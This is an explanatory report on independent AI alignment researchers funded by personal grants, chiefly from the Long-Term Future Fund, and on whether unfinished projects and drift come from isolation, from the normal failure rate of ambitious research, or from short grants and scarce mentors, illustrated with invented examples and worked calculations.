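# Unfinished projects, isolation and drift among independent alignment researchers

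## Who independent alignment researchers are and what their grants ask of them

AI alignment research studies how to make AI systems reliably pursue the goals people intend for them. Some of it is mathematical, such as attempts to define what it means for a machine to have a goal, and some is experimental, such as mechanistic interpretability, which examines the insides of trained neural networks to find out how they compute their answers. AI companies, universities and nonprofits employ people to do this work, but independent researchers do it on personal grants or savings, with no employer, supervisor or team directing them.

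The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) supported many of these people. It was part of EA Funds, a grantmaking organisation in the effective altruism movement, whose members try to direct money and careers to where they do the most good. Between 2017 and August 2026, when its managers announced its closure, the LTFF made more than 820 grants worth just under $35 million, by EA Funds' count, an average of roughly $42,000 each. These included grants to organisations and to biosecurity and community projects, so the total does not show how many people the fund paid to do alignment research independently.

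### From application to renewal

A solo project usually starts with a short form. In EA Funds' *Get funding for your high-impact project*, the entry point that the LTFF shared with its sister funds, the offer was a grant of $1,000 to $500,000 for an application that took less than an hour. The fund's managers, most of whom spent the bulk of their time on research or on running organisations, then looked into the applicant and voted. Bergal, Habryka and colleagues, in *Long-Term Future Fund*, a payout report for the second half of 2021, gave an acceptance rate of 54%, leaving out applications that the fund turned down at first sight. (A payout report is a funder's public account of the grants it made in a round, usually with the reasons for them and seldom with their results.)

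Successful applicants typically received a stipend for three to twelve months. Two fairly ordinary cases come from the payout report that Zhang, Parikh and colleagues wrote for May 2023 to March 2024. Sviatoslav Chalnev received $35,000 for six months of independent interpretability research and accompanying open-source tools. Nicky Pochinkov received $71,695 for twelve months of work on whether a language model's abilities can be separated into modules, and on how to model a system's goals and long-term behaviour. Some grants had much broader purposes. David Udell's $80,000 covered a year's stipend and computing costs for "full-time technical AI alignment research", with no narrower question specified.

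When the money runs out, the researcher applies again, takes a job or leaves. John Wentworth is the clearest example of repeated renewal. The Long-Term Future Fund's *May 2021* (2021) report lists $35,000 for him to test the natural abstraction hypothesis, which is roughly that very different learning systems end up with the same high-level concepts. Later that year the fund recommended him to a private funder for $50,000 and six months of general research, and in January 2024 it gave him $200,000 for a year. A newcomer could expect a smaller, shorter grant. In late 2021 a researcher using the pseudonym Gurkenglas got $14,125 for three months' work on an interpretability tool, and the fund manager responsible wrote that the project would be worth renewing if the results showed promise. The managers generally held renewals to a higher standard than first grants.

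For other people the grant was a bridge to employment. Adam Shimi, who had just finished a doctorate in theoretical computer science, received $60,000 in 2021 for a year of independent research while he looked for a position, and another $17,355 some months later when funds ran tight. Adam Gleave, the manager who wrote up the first grant, said he set a fairly high bar for long solo projects. He made an exception partly because Shimi already had research experience and partly because Evan Hubinger, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on alignment theory, was informally mentoring him for about an hour a week.

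Shimi's weekly hour suggests that the line between independent and supervised research is blurry. Many applicants come out of MATS, a training programme that pairs newcomers with experienced alignment researchers for a few months, and at least ten of the grants that Zhang and colleagues list paid for work that grew out of it. Some of those grantees kept their mentors, while others worked alone from then on. Bilal Chughtai received $48,084 personally, but Neel Nanda, an established interpretability researcher, was to supervise the project, so it falls outside the definition used here. Counting every personal stipend as solo research would therefore include many supervised people.

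### Research grants and upskilling grants

Funders give individuals money either to do research or to build their research skills. Research grants, such as Chalnev's and Pochinkov's, pay for knowledge, and Pochinkov's specified where the results would appear. Upskilling grants pay for someone to become a more capable researcher, so the lack of a paper doesn't mean that the grant failed. Alex Infanger's $19,200 paid for three months of practice with PyTorch, a standard programming library for neural networks, and with safety research, as well as for running an online course. Bart Bussmann's $9,057 paid for two months to find out whether alignment research suited him, and the only output he promised was a written reflection on the process.

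Many grants combine study and research. Philip Quirke received $61,000 for six months of study to speed up a career change, but the grant's deliverables included a paper and software. An anonymous grantee received $63,242 for six months of planned work that included linear algebra, probability theory, independent interpretability research and a group project. How one classifies such grants can substantially change the estimated share of research grants that produced research.

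### What grantees owe, and to whom

Grantees' duties are light. In the Long-Term Future Fund's *April 2019* (2019) report, Oliver Habryka, one of the managers, wrote that grantees had only to spend the money on the project they had applied for "in some fashion" and respect any legal restrictions required by the Centre for Effective Altruism, the fund's parent charity. The Centre also wanted a progress report from every grantee on how they had spent the money. Applicants for renewal faced a detailed evaluation of their past work. The managers reviewed other grants informally, mostly those that had been controversial or had turned out unusually well or badly, since many grants were too small to justify a closer look.

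None of this obliged grantees to publish, and outsiders had no way to follow how their work was judged. Three of the 2019 grants, $30,000 each to David Girardo, Nikhil Kunapuli and Anand Srinivasan, paid for what the fund called deconfusion research, meaning attempts to make vague concepts in AI safety precise. Alex Zhu, the fund manager who recommended the grants, wrote in a public report that he learned a lot about AI safety whenever he talked with the three, and that researchers at MIRI would assess the quality of their work.

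Public information about individual grants became scarcer after November 2021. In *Public reports are now optional for EA Funds grantees*, abergal and Jonas_ (2021) told individual applicants that declining a public report would very rarely affect their chances. In the comments, abergal explained that people had been staying away from the funds to avoid publicity, some because they worried about future jobs and some because they wanted money for mental health support. One commenter objected that donors could no longer see what kinds of grants they were paying for, and suggested publishing categories without names. Abergal liked the idea but wanted grantees to be free to refuse even that, and thought the benefit of funding more people outweighed the loss of transparency. Over the eleven months to March 2024, 25 grantees with a total of $790,251 asked for anonymity, and 13 with a total of $529,819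 asked for no public report. These figures cover every field the fund supported.

Even a full entry in a payout report mostly describes what the grantee planned to do. Zhang and colleagues note that the stated purposes are usually short descriptions from grantees' applications, and they describe outcomes for only a few highlighted grants. EA Funds' *Grants Database* lists 1,591 recommended grants from all its funds between 2017 and 2025, which users can sort by date, fund, amount and grantee. It is a good tool for finding out who got money, but an outsider who wants to know what a grant produced generally has to find something the researcher chose to post.

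Independent alignment researchers usually post their work on LessWrong, a public discussion site about reasoning and AI, or on the Alignment Forum, a companion site where members post technical alignment work. Neither site requires peer review before posting, and any review comes in the comments. Academic publication is a separate step that costs more. Lisa Thiergart and Monte MacDiarmid had already written up their work on steering language models on LessWrong when the LTFF granted them $40,000 to work with outside writers to turn it into a paper that an academic conference would accept.

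### Who funds individuals in 2026

Support for individuals from the Long-Term Future Fund had become less dependable before the fund closed. In its first round of 2025, the fund took applications until 15 February and aimed to pay out most of the money by 30 April. A commenter on the announcement quoted the application form as ruling out grants that ran past 31 August, so a researcher who had to wait for the payment could plan for about four months of work. After a pause in grantmaking, EA Funds' *Evaluation Process Update* told individuals to expect a longer wait, because registered charities now came first.

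The Long-Term Future Fund's *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, from August 2026, gives several reasons for the closure, including that the managers had other work they thought more valuable. It also lists grants to individuals among the kinds that caused trouble for the parent charity. A charity has to show public benefit, which can be hard when the recipient is one person reading and thinking at home. For this reason, the managers passed a $60,000 grant for independent study to a private funder in 2021. About $2.8 million of the remaining balance is to go to existing applicants and similar projects, and Giving What We Can's *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* puts the last round in late 2026.

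Three sources of money for individuals remain open. EA Funds has launched a successor, the Transformative AI Fund, which takes applications at any time and expects most grants to be under $150,000. Its seed money of about $1 million would cover six or seven grants of that size, though it hopes to raise much more. It plans to publish quarterly reports with aggregate figures, including some assessment of impact, and says that most grants will return little or nothing. Lightcone Commons, a platform on which funders choose whose recommendations to follow, expects to distribute about $20 million in its first round and hopes to run another round every three months. It handles grants to individuals, charities and companies, and has taken over most of the LTFF's pending applications.

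Coefficient Giving's *Career development and transition funding* is the third and is for upskilling. Coefficient Giving, the large foundation formerly called Open Philanthropy, asks for a proposal and a personal statement of at most 250 words each, a budget and a CV, and aims to answer within six weeks. One applicant it has in mind is a recent physics PhD who wants to spend six months on a self-guided machine learning curriculum and some interpretability projects. Recipients must tell the foundation about any other income during the grant, and its *Frequently Asked Questions (Individuals)* has a section on reporting requirements, but the published terms do not require a paper. Someone who wants to study alone for half a year can therefore still apply to a large foundation, but someone who wants to pursue an agenda alone for a year depends mostly on two funding schemes that are only months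 old.

### The outcomes at issue

Four things can go wrong with solo research in ways that concern people other than the researcher. The examples that follow are invented.

In this report, a project is unfinished if funded work stopped without a write-up. A write-up is any public document that lets others learn what the project found, or that it failed. For example, someone gets six months of funding to build an interpretability tool, gets stuck in the fourth month, accepts a job and never posts anything about the tool.

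A research agenda drifts when it gradually moves towards questions, terms and standards that few other people share or can assess. For example, a theorist might set out to define what a goal is, coin a dozen terms, and after three years be able to discuss the work with only two friends.

An unreviewed error is a mistake that nobody competent has checked for. For example, a bug in the code produces a striking graph, and readers praise the post without running the code.

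The feedback interval is the time between when a researcher makes a mistake and when someone or something reveals it. Feedback is slow when this interval is long, as when a researcher adopts a false assumption in January and first hears the objection in October.

Unfinished projects are the easiest of the four to look for and the easiest to misread, because having no write-up, no result and no value are three different things. An outsider can search for a write-up but may miss work that appeared under a co-author's name. The researcher may be the only one who knows whether the project produced a result. A disappointing result can still be valuable. Joshua Clymer used a $1,500 grant for computing time to help show that models trained to follow instructions on easy tasks do not naturally follow them on hard ones, and he and his co-authors published the finding.

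The value of a grant is even harder to judge. Coefficient Giving funded Bryce Cai for three to six months of career transition, and he planned to work through introductory projects in interpretability and related fields. He dropped the plan when SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, offered him an internship, and he now works there full-time on evaluations that AI developers use. Someone who looked for the interpretability projects would have recorded a failure. Even when work is published, people can disagree about its value. Linchuan Zhang counted work on sparse autoencoders, a technique for finding human-readable features inside a language model, among the most meaningful safety advances of 2023, including work by independent researchers whom the LTFF had funded. A senior figure in the field who read his draft objected strongly that Anthropic's version was worth far more, because only Anthropic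 had given enough evidence for others to build on. When a grant leaves no public trace, it is safe to conclude that outsiders cannot learn from it, which is a real loss, but not that the money was wasted.

There are three main explanations for unfinished projects and drift among independent alignment researchers. One is that working alone causes them, because nobody is close enough to notice a stalled project, a private vocabulary or a mistake. Another is that most ambitious research fails wherever people do it, so a funder who practises hits-based giving, which means backing many probable failures for the sake of a few large successes, should expect many projects to come to nothing. The third is that the conditions of the work are to blame, especially grants too short to finish anything difficult and a shortage of experienced people to guide grantees.

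## The view that working alone causes the failures

The clearest statement of this view comes from Daniel Eth, a researcher who was then a guest manager at the Long-Term Future Fund, in the fund's May 2021 report. He supported Tegan McCaslin's application for a third grant, of $80,401, for her independent work on AI forecasting and strategy, but he also used his write-up to warn long-term independent researchers in general. The largest pitfall he saw was research "becoming detached from the actual concerns of a field and thereby producing negligible value". He also worried about "a general lack of feedback loops", both for particular projects and for the researcher's own skills.

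Eth added that independent work often gets less attention than equally good work from an organisation, because nobody naturally passes it around. He thought this had happened to McCaslin. He suggested that she get more feedback and readers by sharing unfinished work more widely, for example on the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's discussion site. The person who drafted the site's entry *Independent research* later proposed, in a comment on it, that someone summarise Eth's passage in the entry as an account of the drawbacks.

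Eth saw no sign of the main problem, research becoming detached, in McCaslin's own work. He liked her choice of questions, such as how bird and primate brains compare, partly because he expected many academics to dismiss such work as too speculative. His warning is therefore an experienced person's guess about what tends to go wrong, and he wrote it while recommending someone who mostly hadn't had those problems.

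Other managers acted on similar beliefs. Adam Gleave set a high bar for long solo projects because he believed "it is hard to be a productive researcher in isolation", and he valued Adam Shimi's weekly hour with Evan Hubinger because it gave Shimi accountability and an independent perspective. Hubinger thought much better of an anonymous $33,000 project because the applicant would work closely with people at an established safety organisation. Writing about an earlier grant to David Manheim, who studies risks from AI, Oliver Habryka said he probably wouldn't have recommended it without Manheim's record of thinking in public, and would hesitate to fund him again if Manheim stopped.

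A few weeks later the managers defended this caution. Jonas_ (2021) announced in *You can now apply to EA Funds anytime! (LTFF & EAIF only)* that the fund would take applications all year round, and the commenter xccf objected that its managers were sceptical of independent researchers. Habryka replied on 18 June 2021 that this misdescribed him, and that he knew of almost no other funder that had supported as many of them. But he did think that independent research was "a pretty big trap" for certain people, and that for some of them it would be "a really big waste of human capital". Jonas Vollmer, who had posted the announcement, said that independent research was hard psychologically and intellectually, and that the fund wanted to avoid paying people to do it when they might do much better in an organisation.

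Habryka's claim is about some people and does not make isolation the general explanation for the failures. In the same comment, he expected many great things to come out of independent research. Vollmer believed that the LTFF's highest-rated grant ever had gone to an independent researcher. In the round that Eth helped judge, four of the six managers gave John Wentworth's application the maximum score. Neither Habryka nor Vollmer said how many people fall into the trap, or how a funder could recognise them beforehand.

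The case for founding more AI safety organisations includes a stronger claim, that solo research is at best a temporary solution for a small minority of people. The reasoning is that almost anyone with a family or an established career will refuse the risk, and that most people are happier and more productive in a team. Founders of such organisations have an obvious interest in making this argument. Most of it concerns who can take the risk of working alone, which is little evidence about whether their projects fail. The claim about productivity is relevant to failure, but it rests on personal experience rather than measurement. The argument is also indirectly relevant, because if people do solo research only until a job comes along, some of them will leave in the middle of a project.

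### How isolation could produce the failures

The managers gave reasons to worry but did not explain how working without colleagues might keep a project from producing results. An invented example shows how that might happen.

A researcher has a 26-week grant to find out whether a language model keeps track of which statements are true. She records the model's internal activity as it processes true and false statements, then trains a simple classifier on the recordings. The classifier tells them apart almost perfectly, but nearly all the false statements in her dataset contain the word "not", and the classifier has only learned to detect that word.

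In a team, someone would probably have looked through the dataset before she started. Here nobody questions the plan, because nobody else has a reason to read it. The mistake lasts because the results look good and she builds a second tool on top of the first. When she notices the problem in week 16, she has already told several friends that the project is going well, so she postpones a call with one and doesn't send another the draft she promised. Either friend could have told her that she could repair the dataset in a few days, or that the failure was worth a short post. Instead she spends ten weeks on a rescue that doesn't work, and when the money runs out she publishes nothing.

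Embarrassment turns this into a loop. Working alone would otherwise only delay correction, but when the researcher is embarrassed, each mistake reduces contact with the people who might catch the next one. Someone who started the grant with a monthly call may have no calls by the end. The funders also offer the least evidence for this step. None of the managers' remarks above mentions embarrassment, so the evidence would have to come from researchers' own accounts of isolation.

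Small changes to the story produce the other failures. If the researcher never notices the word "not", she publishes an error without review. If she explains the odd results with her own theory and spends a year extending it, her agenda begins to drift.

Eth's point about skills implies a longer-term harm. A colleague who spots the bad dataset also teaches her to look for such shortcuts next time. Without that lesson, she will probably make the same kind of mistake in her next project, which a renewed grant would fund.

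### What a longer feedback interval costs

A simple calculation gives a sense of how much time is at stake. The numbers are illustrative and do not come from grant records.

Suppose that a fatal flaw is equally likely to enter a project at any moment, and that a reviewer examines the work every T weeks. The researcher continues the flawed project until the next review, which is anywhere from zero to T weeks away, so she wastes T/2 weeks on average. With weekly reviews, the average is half a week. If the only review comes at the end of a 26-week grant, the average is 13 weeks, or half the grant.

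These figures assume that the reviewer always recognises the flaw, that the researcher never finds it herself, that she stops as soon as she hears about it, and that everything she did after the flaw arose is worthless. The result is quite sensitive to the reviewer's ability:

| Review during a 26-week grant | Average weeks wasted |
| --- | --- |
| Weekly, and the reviewer always spots the flaw | 0.5 |
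| Every 13 weeks, and the reviewer always spots the flaw | 6.5 |
| Only at the end | 13 |
| Weekly, and the reviewer has a one-in-ten chance of spotting the flaw each time | about 6.3 |
| Weekly, but the reviewer can never spot half of all flaws | 6.75 |

Even a poor reviewer who comes every week halves the loss if each review is a fresh chance to see the problem. That is plausible for a bug in the code, but less so for a mistaken assumption that the reviewer shares, because someone who missed it in the first week will probably miss it in the tenth. The last row of the table is a better guide to conceptual work, where shared assumptions are common.

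Solo researchers also find some of their own mistakes. If the researcher has a one-in-ten chance each week of noticing the flaw herself, she wastes about 6.3 weeks without a reviewer. A perfect weekly reviewer would then save her just under six weeks, compared with twelve and a half if she would never have noticed the flaw herself.

If she spends half a day each week preparing for and attending a review, that takes 13 working days over the grant, or 2.6 working weeks. In the simplest version of the calculation, weekly review saves her more time than it takes only if more than about one project in five develops a fatal flaw. If she is fairly good at catching her own errors, the threshold rises to almost one in two. Less frequent review looks like a better use of her time, because a monthly meeting would cut the average loss from 13 weeks to about two with roughly a quarter of the preparation.

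The calculation understates the time lost by working alone because it assumes that the flaw arises along the way. Sometimes the plan is wrong from the first day, like the dataset in the example. A researcher whose only review comes at the end would then waste all 26 weeks, compared with one week for a researcher who has weekly reviews. The calculation also leaves out embarrassment, which would make reviews rarer just when a researcher needed them.

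The view that working alone causes the failures doesn't account for reviewers who reject good ideas. Hubinger wrote in the Long-Term Future Fund's report that he would have supported Wentworth even if he hadn't found Wentworth's current project exciting. He wanted researchers with a strong record to have "a sort of tenure", so that they felt comfortable pursuing ideas that others did not find promising. A colleague who questions every plan each week could easily talk a researcher out of such ideas.

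### Why colleagues are not enough

Working with others does not guarantee competent feedback. AI Safety Camp brings newcomers together to try alignment research, and Habryka looked at the output of its second camp. Every attendee had produced something, such as a write-up or a code repository, but he found no sign that any alignment researcher had commented on the work. He thought the format might be partly to blame, since a repository takes a long time to examine. The attendees had teammates and had shared their results, yet they may have received no expert feedback on their research directions. This also weakens the case for Eth's remedy of posting unfinished work, which helps only if a capable person reads it.

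Colleagues can also pull research away from a funder's concerns. Gleave wrote about a doctoral student at Oxford who received $41,869 from the LTFF. The student had an adviser and an impressive list of publications, including a joint first-author paper in *Science* on government responses to COVID-19, but none of his work had focused directly on improving the long-term future, the fund's purpose. Gleave thought it reasonable for a student to begin by imitating the people nearby, since they can give the most detailed feedback on their own subject. He also estimated a chance of around 25% that the student would not change direction within three years, and said that he would then regret the grant. Academics could still assess the student's work even if it remained detached from the fund's concerns.

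Working without an employer is different from working without contact. Shimi had no employer, but he heard from an informed critic once a week. The EA Forum's draft entry leaves open whether collaborative research should count as independent. Some advocates of new organisations recommend that groups of two to five people work together for six months on grant money and disband if they find nothing worth continuing. Eth's argument and the calculation both support frequent, competent criticism. A job is probably the most reliable way to get it, but a funder who accepted the whole argument could still pay one person to work independently and another to review the work.

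### Whether applicants know better than funders

The main reply to the managers came from xccf, on 19 June, in the discussion under Jonas_'s announcement. xccf argued that applicants know far more than a busy grantmaker about their own psychology, the nature of their research and how well they would fit into various organisations, so they are better placed to decide whether to work alone. A fund that steers them elsewhere, in xccf's view, is being paternalistic. To show that funders and researchers can want different things, xccf cited a poll of scientists who had received money from Fast Grants, a rapid funding programme. Almost 80% said that they would make major changes to their research if funders relaxed the limits on how they could spend their grants. Vollmer answered that those scientists' usual funder, the US National Institutes of Health, worked in a very different setting.

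xccf added that grantmakers get little feedback themselves, and that applicants who want their money tend to defer to them. This criticism is fair, because a manager who turns someone down on the grounds that solo research would be a trap may never learn whether the prediction was right. The Long-Term Future Fund's 2026 closing announcement gives the point some support, since the manager who wrote it thought that grantmakers rarely understand any area deeply without many years of prior experience. Most of the fund's managers had other jobs in the field, which makes their views on research more credible than a typical official's but gives them no special knowledge of an applicant's temperament.

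The reply works better against Vollmer than against Eth. Applicants know whether they have a job offer, whether they can stand being alone all day and whether any organisation wants their kind of project. For someone whose only way into the field is a grant, the comparison with working in a good team is irrelevant. But a first-time applicant has usually never spent a year working alone, and a manager may have watched many people try. More importantly, knowing yourself does not tell you which of your assumptions is false. The researcher in the example could have described her habits and ambitions perfectly and still missed the word "not". The reply is a good reason to let applicants decide how they work, but it does not show that they will catch their own mistakes.

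Later in the exchange, xccf argued that graduate school was a worse trap, because it could waste just as much talent and lasted five to ten times as long. A fund manager was also more hesitant to recommend graduate school than independent research, but doubted that the risk grew in proportion to the time, since many people quit a PhD that doesn't suit them. In response, xccf suggested telling independent researchers that they could stop at any point and return the rest of the money. The manager thought the fund had done this a few times, but wasn't sure. The offer wouldn't help a researcher who hadn't noticed anything was wrong, but it might help one who had noticed and was too embarrassed to say so, because she could tell the fund in week 16 and use the remaining ten weeks for something else.

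## The view that failed projects are the price of ambitious research

A funder who pays people to attempt problems that nobody knows how to solve should expect most attempts to fail. On this view, an unfinished project is often an ordinary result of the work, and there is no need to blame isolation. This is the reasoning behind hits-based giving. The managers of the Transformative AI Fund seem to accept something like it, since they expect most of their grants to return little or nothing.

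If this view is right, the share of solo projects that fail is a poor guide to whether solo research is worth funding. The value of the best results matters more, as does whether the same people would have produced them in a job.

### Whether independents produce the best work

An essay on LessWrong urged donors to support talented individuals rather than organisations. It argued, in part, that people in large organisations tend to make similar bets, so spreading money across many individuals gives donors a better chance of funding an unusually good idea. A commenter asked how this fitted with a common belief in AI alignment that most people do worse research independently than in a company, university or nonprofit.

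Another commenter replied that the belief seemed wrong, and that most of the best work seemed to come from independent researchers and very small organisations. This commenter agreed that many independents never make headway on their problem, and that organisations get more reliable output from the people they hire. But the commenter said a large fraction of that output looked harmful on balance, because people who stopped making progress on hard problems ended up in machine learning engineering. The commenter thought that jobs at AI companies had led many alignment researchers into capabilities research, which makes AI systems more powerful without making them safer, and that many academics had done the same or started chasing prestige.

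This is one commenter's impression, given without a list of the best work. It also groups people working alone with people in small teams. The only examples were Redwood Research and the Alignment Research Center, two nonprofits that the commenter said had three or four people each. Researchers there had colleagues who could question their plans, so their success is a reason to fund small teams but almost no evidence about how someone on a personal grant would do. Others judged the field differently. One writer on the EA Forum thought companies were producing a growing share of the best work, but had counted Redwood as one of those companies until a reader corrected the error.

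The commenter's explanation of why organisations look more reliable is more useful. Suppose two researchers try the same idea for detecting lies in a language model, and it fails for both in the fourth month. One works at a company, where her manager moves her to a project on training software, and by the end of the year her name is on a paper. The other has a personal grant and publishes nothing. A count of papers would show one success and one failure, although the ambitious project failed in both cases. Some of the difference in completion rates could therefore come from what people do after a project fails.

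Whether the company gained anything by moving her depends on whether the new work was useful. *What just happened?*, an essay on the alignment community, partly supports the commenter. It describes the boundary between alignment and capabilities research as gradually eroding, and blames the community for being too charitable and too afraid to criticise powerful people. But that is also an opinion, and it concerns the community as a whole. Grant applicants can blur the same boundary. In *Select examples of adverse selection in longtermist grantmaking*, Linch (2023) recalled an application full of buzzwords that managers at the Long-Term Future Fund read closely and still could not distinguish from capabilities research.

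### The comparison with seed investment

Linch, who helped to run the fund, warned new donors that a project still looking for money may be one that other funders have rejected for good reasons. In the comments, Austin, who worked on a small grantmaking platform called Manifund, doubted that the problem deserved much of the platform's effort. He asked whether funding projects to improve the long-term future was more like admitting a class to Harvard or more like seed investment, which is early money for a new company. A university tries to keep the average high, while a seed investor is "black swan farming", in Austin's phrase, and can happily back 99 failures if the portfolio includes the next Facebook.

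Austin thought that seed investment was the better comparison, but admitted that impact is much harder to measure than a company's financial results. This difficulty seriously weakens the comparison for alignment research. A seed investor eventually finds out which company succeeded, because it makes money. Someone who funds a theory of what goals are may still not know after ten years whether it was a breakthrough or a dead end, and can believe all that time that the portfolio contains a great success.

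Jeff Kaufman objected that a seed investor can lose only the investment, while a bad grant can do much more damage. It might pay for combative, unconvincing outreach, or support someone with poor judgement about dangerous information. Austin replied with two imaginary sets of 100 projects:

- One project is worth +1,000, four are worth −100 each and the rest are worth about nothing, for a total of +600. Austin thought that a funder should back projects freely here.
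- Two projects are worth +1,000 each, three are worth −1,000 each and the rest are worth about nothing, for a total of −1,000. Here Austin thought that careful screening mattered a lot.

Even in the happier case, it isn't obvious that a funder should back everything. Suppose a funder could pick ten projects and reliably avoid the harmful ones. Those ten would do better than all 100 if they had more than a 60% chance of including the great success, and they would cost a tenth as much. Austin's answer depends on funders being bad at spotting great projects in advance, which Austin believed they often were. Austin's example was Manifold, a prediction-market company that the startup investor Y Combinator turned down and the blogger Scott Alexander funded. But Manifold's founders could see fairly quickly whether people used their product, and an alignment theorist usually has no comparable early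 feedback.

Kaufman's worry applies less to most solo alignment projects than to outreach. If someone spends six months on an interpretability tool without useful results, the main losses are the money and the time. The main uncertainty about these grants is whether the great successes exist.

### Two invented portfolios

The following numbers are made up. They show how a group of mostly failed projects could still be the better investment.

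Suppose a funder makes 100 grants to people working alone. Seventy yield nothing, 28 yield one unit of value each and two yield 50 units each, for an average of 1.28 units per grant. The funder also makes 100 grants of the same size for work inside organisations. Ninety of these yield one unit each and ten yield nothing, for an average of 0.9. The solo grants yield about 40% more on average, even though far more of them yield nothing.

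That advantage comes entirely from two grants, so fairly small changes to the assumptions can reverse it:

| Assumption | Solo average | Organisational average |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original numbers | 1.28 | 0.90 |
| Neither large solo success happens | 0.28 | 0.90 |
| Only one large solo success happens | 0.78 | 0.90 |
| Each large success is worth 30 units instead of 50 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| One of the two large successes would also have happened in an organisation | 1.28 | 1.39 |
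| A third of the organisational results do one unit of harm each | 1.28 | 0.30 |

The last row roughly represents the LessWrong commenter's claim that much of what organisations produce is harmful. If a third of their results were harmful, solo research would nearly match organisational research even without any large successes. The commenter therefore had two arguments for independent research, one about rare successes and one about the low value of ordinary work in organisations. Someone who thinks most of this ordinary work is useful has to rely on the rare successes alone.

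Large successes are easy to miss in a small sample. The one public evaluation of grantees, discussed two parts later, covered 23 grants. If each solo grant has a 2% chance of producing a large success, the chance that 23 grants include none is 0.98 to the power 23, or about 63%. In a sample with no large success, solo research would look about a third as productive as work in organisations, even though it was the better investment. A funder would need about 150 solo grants for a 95% chance of seeing at least one large success.

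Even a funder who made 100 solo grants would be taking a considerable risk. If each grant has a 2% chance of a large success, there is roughly a 40% chance of getting fewer than two, and the solo grants would then almost certainly do worse than the organisational ones. A large foundation can accept that risk, but a donor who can afford ten grants will probably see only failures and modest results, and may reasonably prefer to fund something more predictable.

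A low completion rate is therefore weak evidence against solo research, but the same arithmetic makes it easy to defend a programme that doesn't work. If solo researchers never produced large successes, a sample of 23 grants would look just like the most likely sample from a programme that did produce them. Someone who was initially 50% confident in the 2% figure should still be about 39% confident after seeing 23 grants without a large success. If the 2% figure were right, the chance of seeing no large success in 300 grants would be about 0.2%, so such a record would make the figure hard to believe. The argument can therefore be tested over a long enough record, provided that someone can recognise a large success.

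### Whether the successes needed independence

Solo grants are the better choice only if some produce very valuable results and most of those results depend on the researcher's independence. In the invented example, solo research loses its advantage if more than about 39% of the large successes would also have happened in an organisation.

Funders think highly of some independent researchers, such as John Wentworth, which is some evidence that ambitious independent projects can succeed. But a high score on a grant application reflects what fund managers hope the applicant will achieve. Better evidence would be a specific result that other researchers have used, with an explanation of why its author could not have produced it while employed.

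A reader of the essay on funding individuals said they had given money to friends who were struggling financially while doing important work, and that a strong majority of those friends later won big grants and contracts from respected organisations. This suggests that someone who knows people well can pick promising ones early. But grants and contracts reflect other funders' confidence, so they don't show that the friends discovered anything. People are also more likely to tell such stories when they turn out well.

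One of the LessWrong commenter's examples bears on independence. A researcher the commenter considered promising had joined an AI lab and was writing a document to persuade colleagues there about which research mattered. The commenter thought this was better than capabilities research, but it had replaced the direct research that had seemed promising. The comparison is a good one because it involves the same person before and after taking a job. But the researcher was anonymous, and nobody can know whether the earlier work would have succeeded.

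A job could plausibly prevent a researcher from making an unusual discovery. The economist Tyler Cowen, who runs a grant programme for individuals called Emergent Ventures, thinks that large philanthropic staffs tend to choose conservative proposals that everyone can agree on. A research organisation may do the same when it decides what its employees should work on. And a researcher who gives up freedom to work at a nonprofit doesn't necessarily get good feedback in return.

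Organisations do have a clear advantage when a replaceable researcher resigns, because someone else can carry on the work, whereas a project funded by a personal grant ends. Another reader of the essay suggested asking whether one person could do the work and whether that person was replaceable. The case for a solo grant is therefore strongest when the idea depends on one person, and weakest for something like a software tool that several competent people could build. If a funder pays someone to build such a tool alone and it disappears, the funder can't justify the loss on the grounds that great discoveries are rare.

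### Failures that nobody writes up

Hits-based giving is a reason to accept that a project failed, but it doesn't justify the researcher keeping quiet about it. A great success elsewhere in the portfolio may make up for the funder's loss, but without a report of the failure, the next person may not know which approach has already failed.

If a researcher spends 26 weeks on an idea that doesn't work, and one week of writing might save somebody else from repeating the whole project, the write-up is worth the time if its chance of doing so is more than about one in 26, or 4%. This ignores the time other people spend reading it. Others can also learn little from some failures, and a researcher who lost interest after a month could explain that in a sentence. But for a technical idea that seemed good enough to fund, a 4% threshold seems low.

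Shimi, the computer scientist the fund supported in 2021, later ran Refine, a programme meant to create independent researchers with original agendas. Refine seems to have missed its goals, but he published a retrospective that anyone planning a similar programme can learn from.

Some grantees leave no record of their work, even for the funder. In one of Linch's examples of a rejected application, the applicant sounded smart and had a promising proposal, but had produced no results from an earlier research grant, not even negative ones, and had never explained why. Linch altered or merged some of the examples to protect applicants, so they can't establish how often this happens, but they do show that at least one manager at a fund that supported speculative research considered silence a reason to refuse more money.

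A commenter called Yellow thought grantmakers should publicly acknowledge grants that achieved nothing, as openness about their own decisions and not as an attack on the grantee. But when an individual had failed once on a small grant, Yellow preferred to let the matter go so that the person could try again with another funder. Linch also thought grantmakers should keep some explanations from each other, such as a family tragedy that a grantee had mentioned in confidence. A funder could respect both wishes by describing the technical approach and why it failed, without naming the researcher or discussing her circumstances. In a field this small, though, a detailed description might still identify her.

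### Who pays for the failures

A funder that spreads its money across 100 people can be satisfied with the overall results while most of those people are disappointed, because each of them has only one career. Suppose someone receives five one-year grants, each with the odds in the invented solo portfolio. She has about a 90% chance of never producing a large success, and about a 17% chance of producing nothing in five years.

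She probably wouldn't receive all five grants. Linch thought mediocre results from an earlier grant might be the most common reason for rejection among the examples, ahead of missing results or bad character. A fund has good reason to look at past work, because it may indicate ability. But if success is mostly luck, refusing a second grant punishes people for taking the kind of risk the funder wanted. A researcher who understands this will choose a safer project, and the funder will get fewer of the long shots whose successes were supposed to justify the failures.

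*A quick list of some problems in AI alignment as a field* describes independent research as promising but dependent on a patchwork of grants, and points out that people have to study for a long time before they are good enough to get one. If the first project fails without a write-up, the researcher may have little to show an employer for the years of study or the grant, and no colleague who can vouch for the work.

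These terms also limit who applies. *There should be more AI safety orgs* describes a huge selection bias against people with families or established careers, and adds that women seem more reluctant than men to do independent research, though only on anecdotal evidence. Besides raising a question of fairness, this weakens hits-based giving, which depends on reaching the few people who might do something exceptional. Some of them will never apply because they can't risk failing. A funder could make the risk easier to accept by paying for an extra month after a failed six-month project, on condition that the researcher spend part of it writing up what went wrong and the rest looking for work. That would add about a sixth to the cost of the stipend.

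## The view that short grants and missing mentors are to blame

Independence itself may do little harm. On this view, a capable person can do good alignment research without an employer, but not with only six months of funding, gaps in their background knowledge and no experienced person to consult. If so, funders could prevent many failures by giving longer grants, letting newcomers study first and finding them mentors, while leaving them independent.

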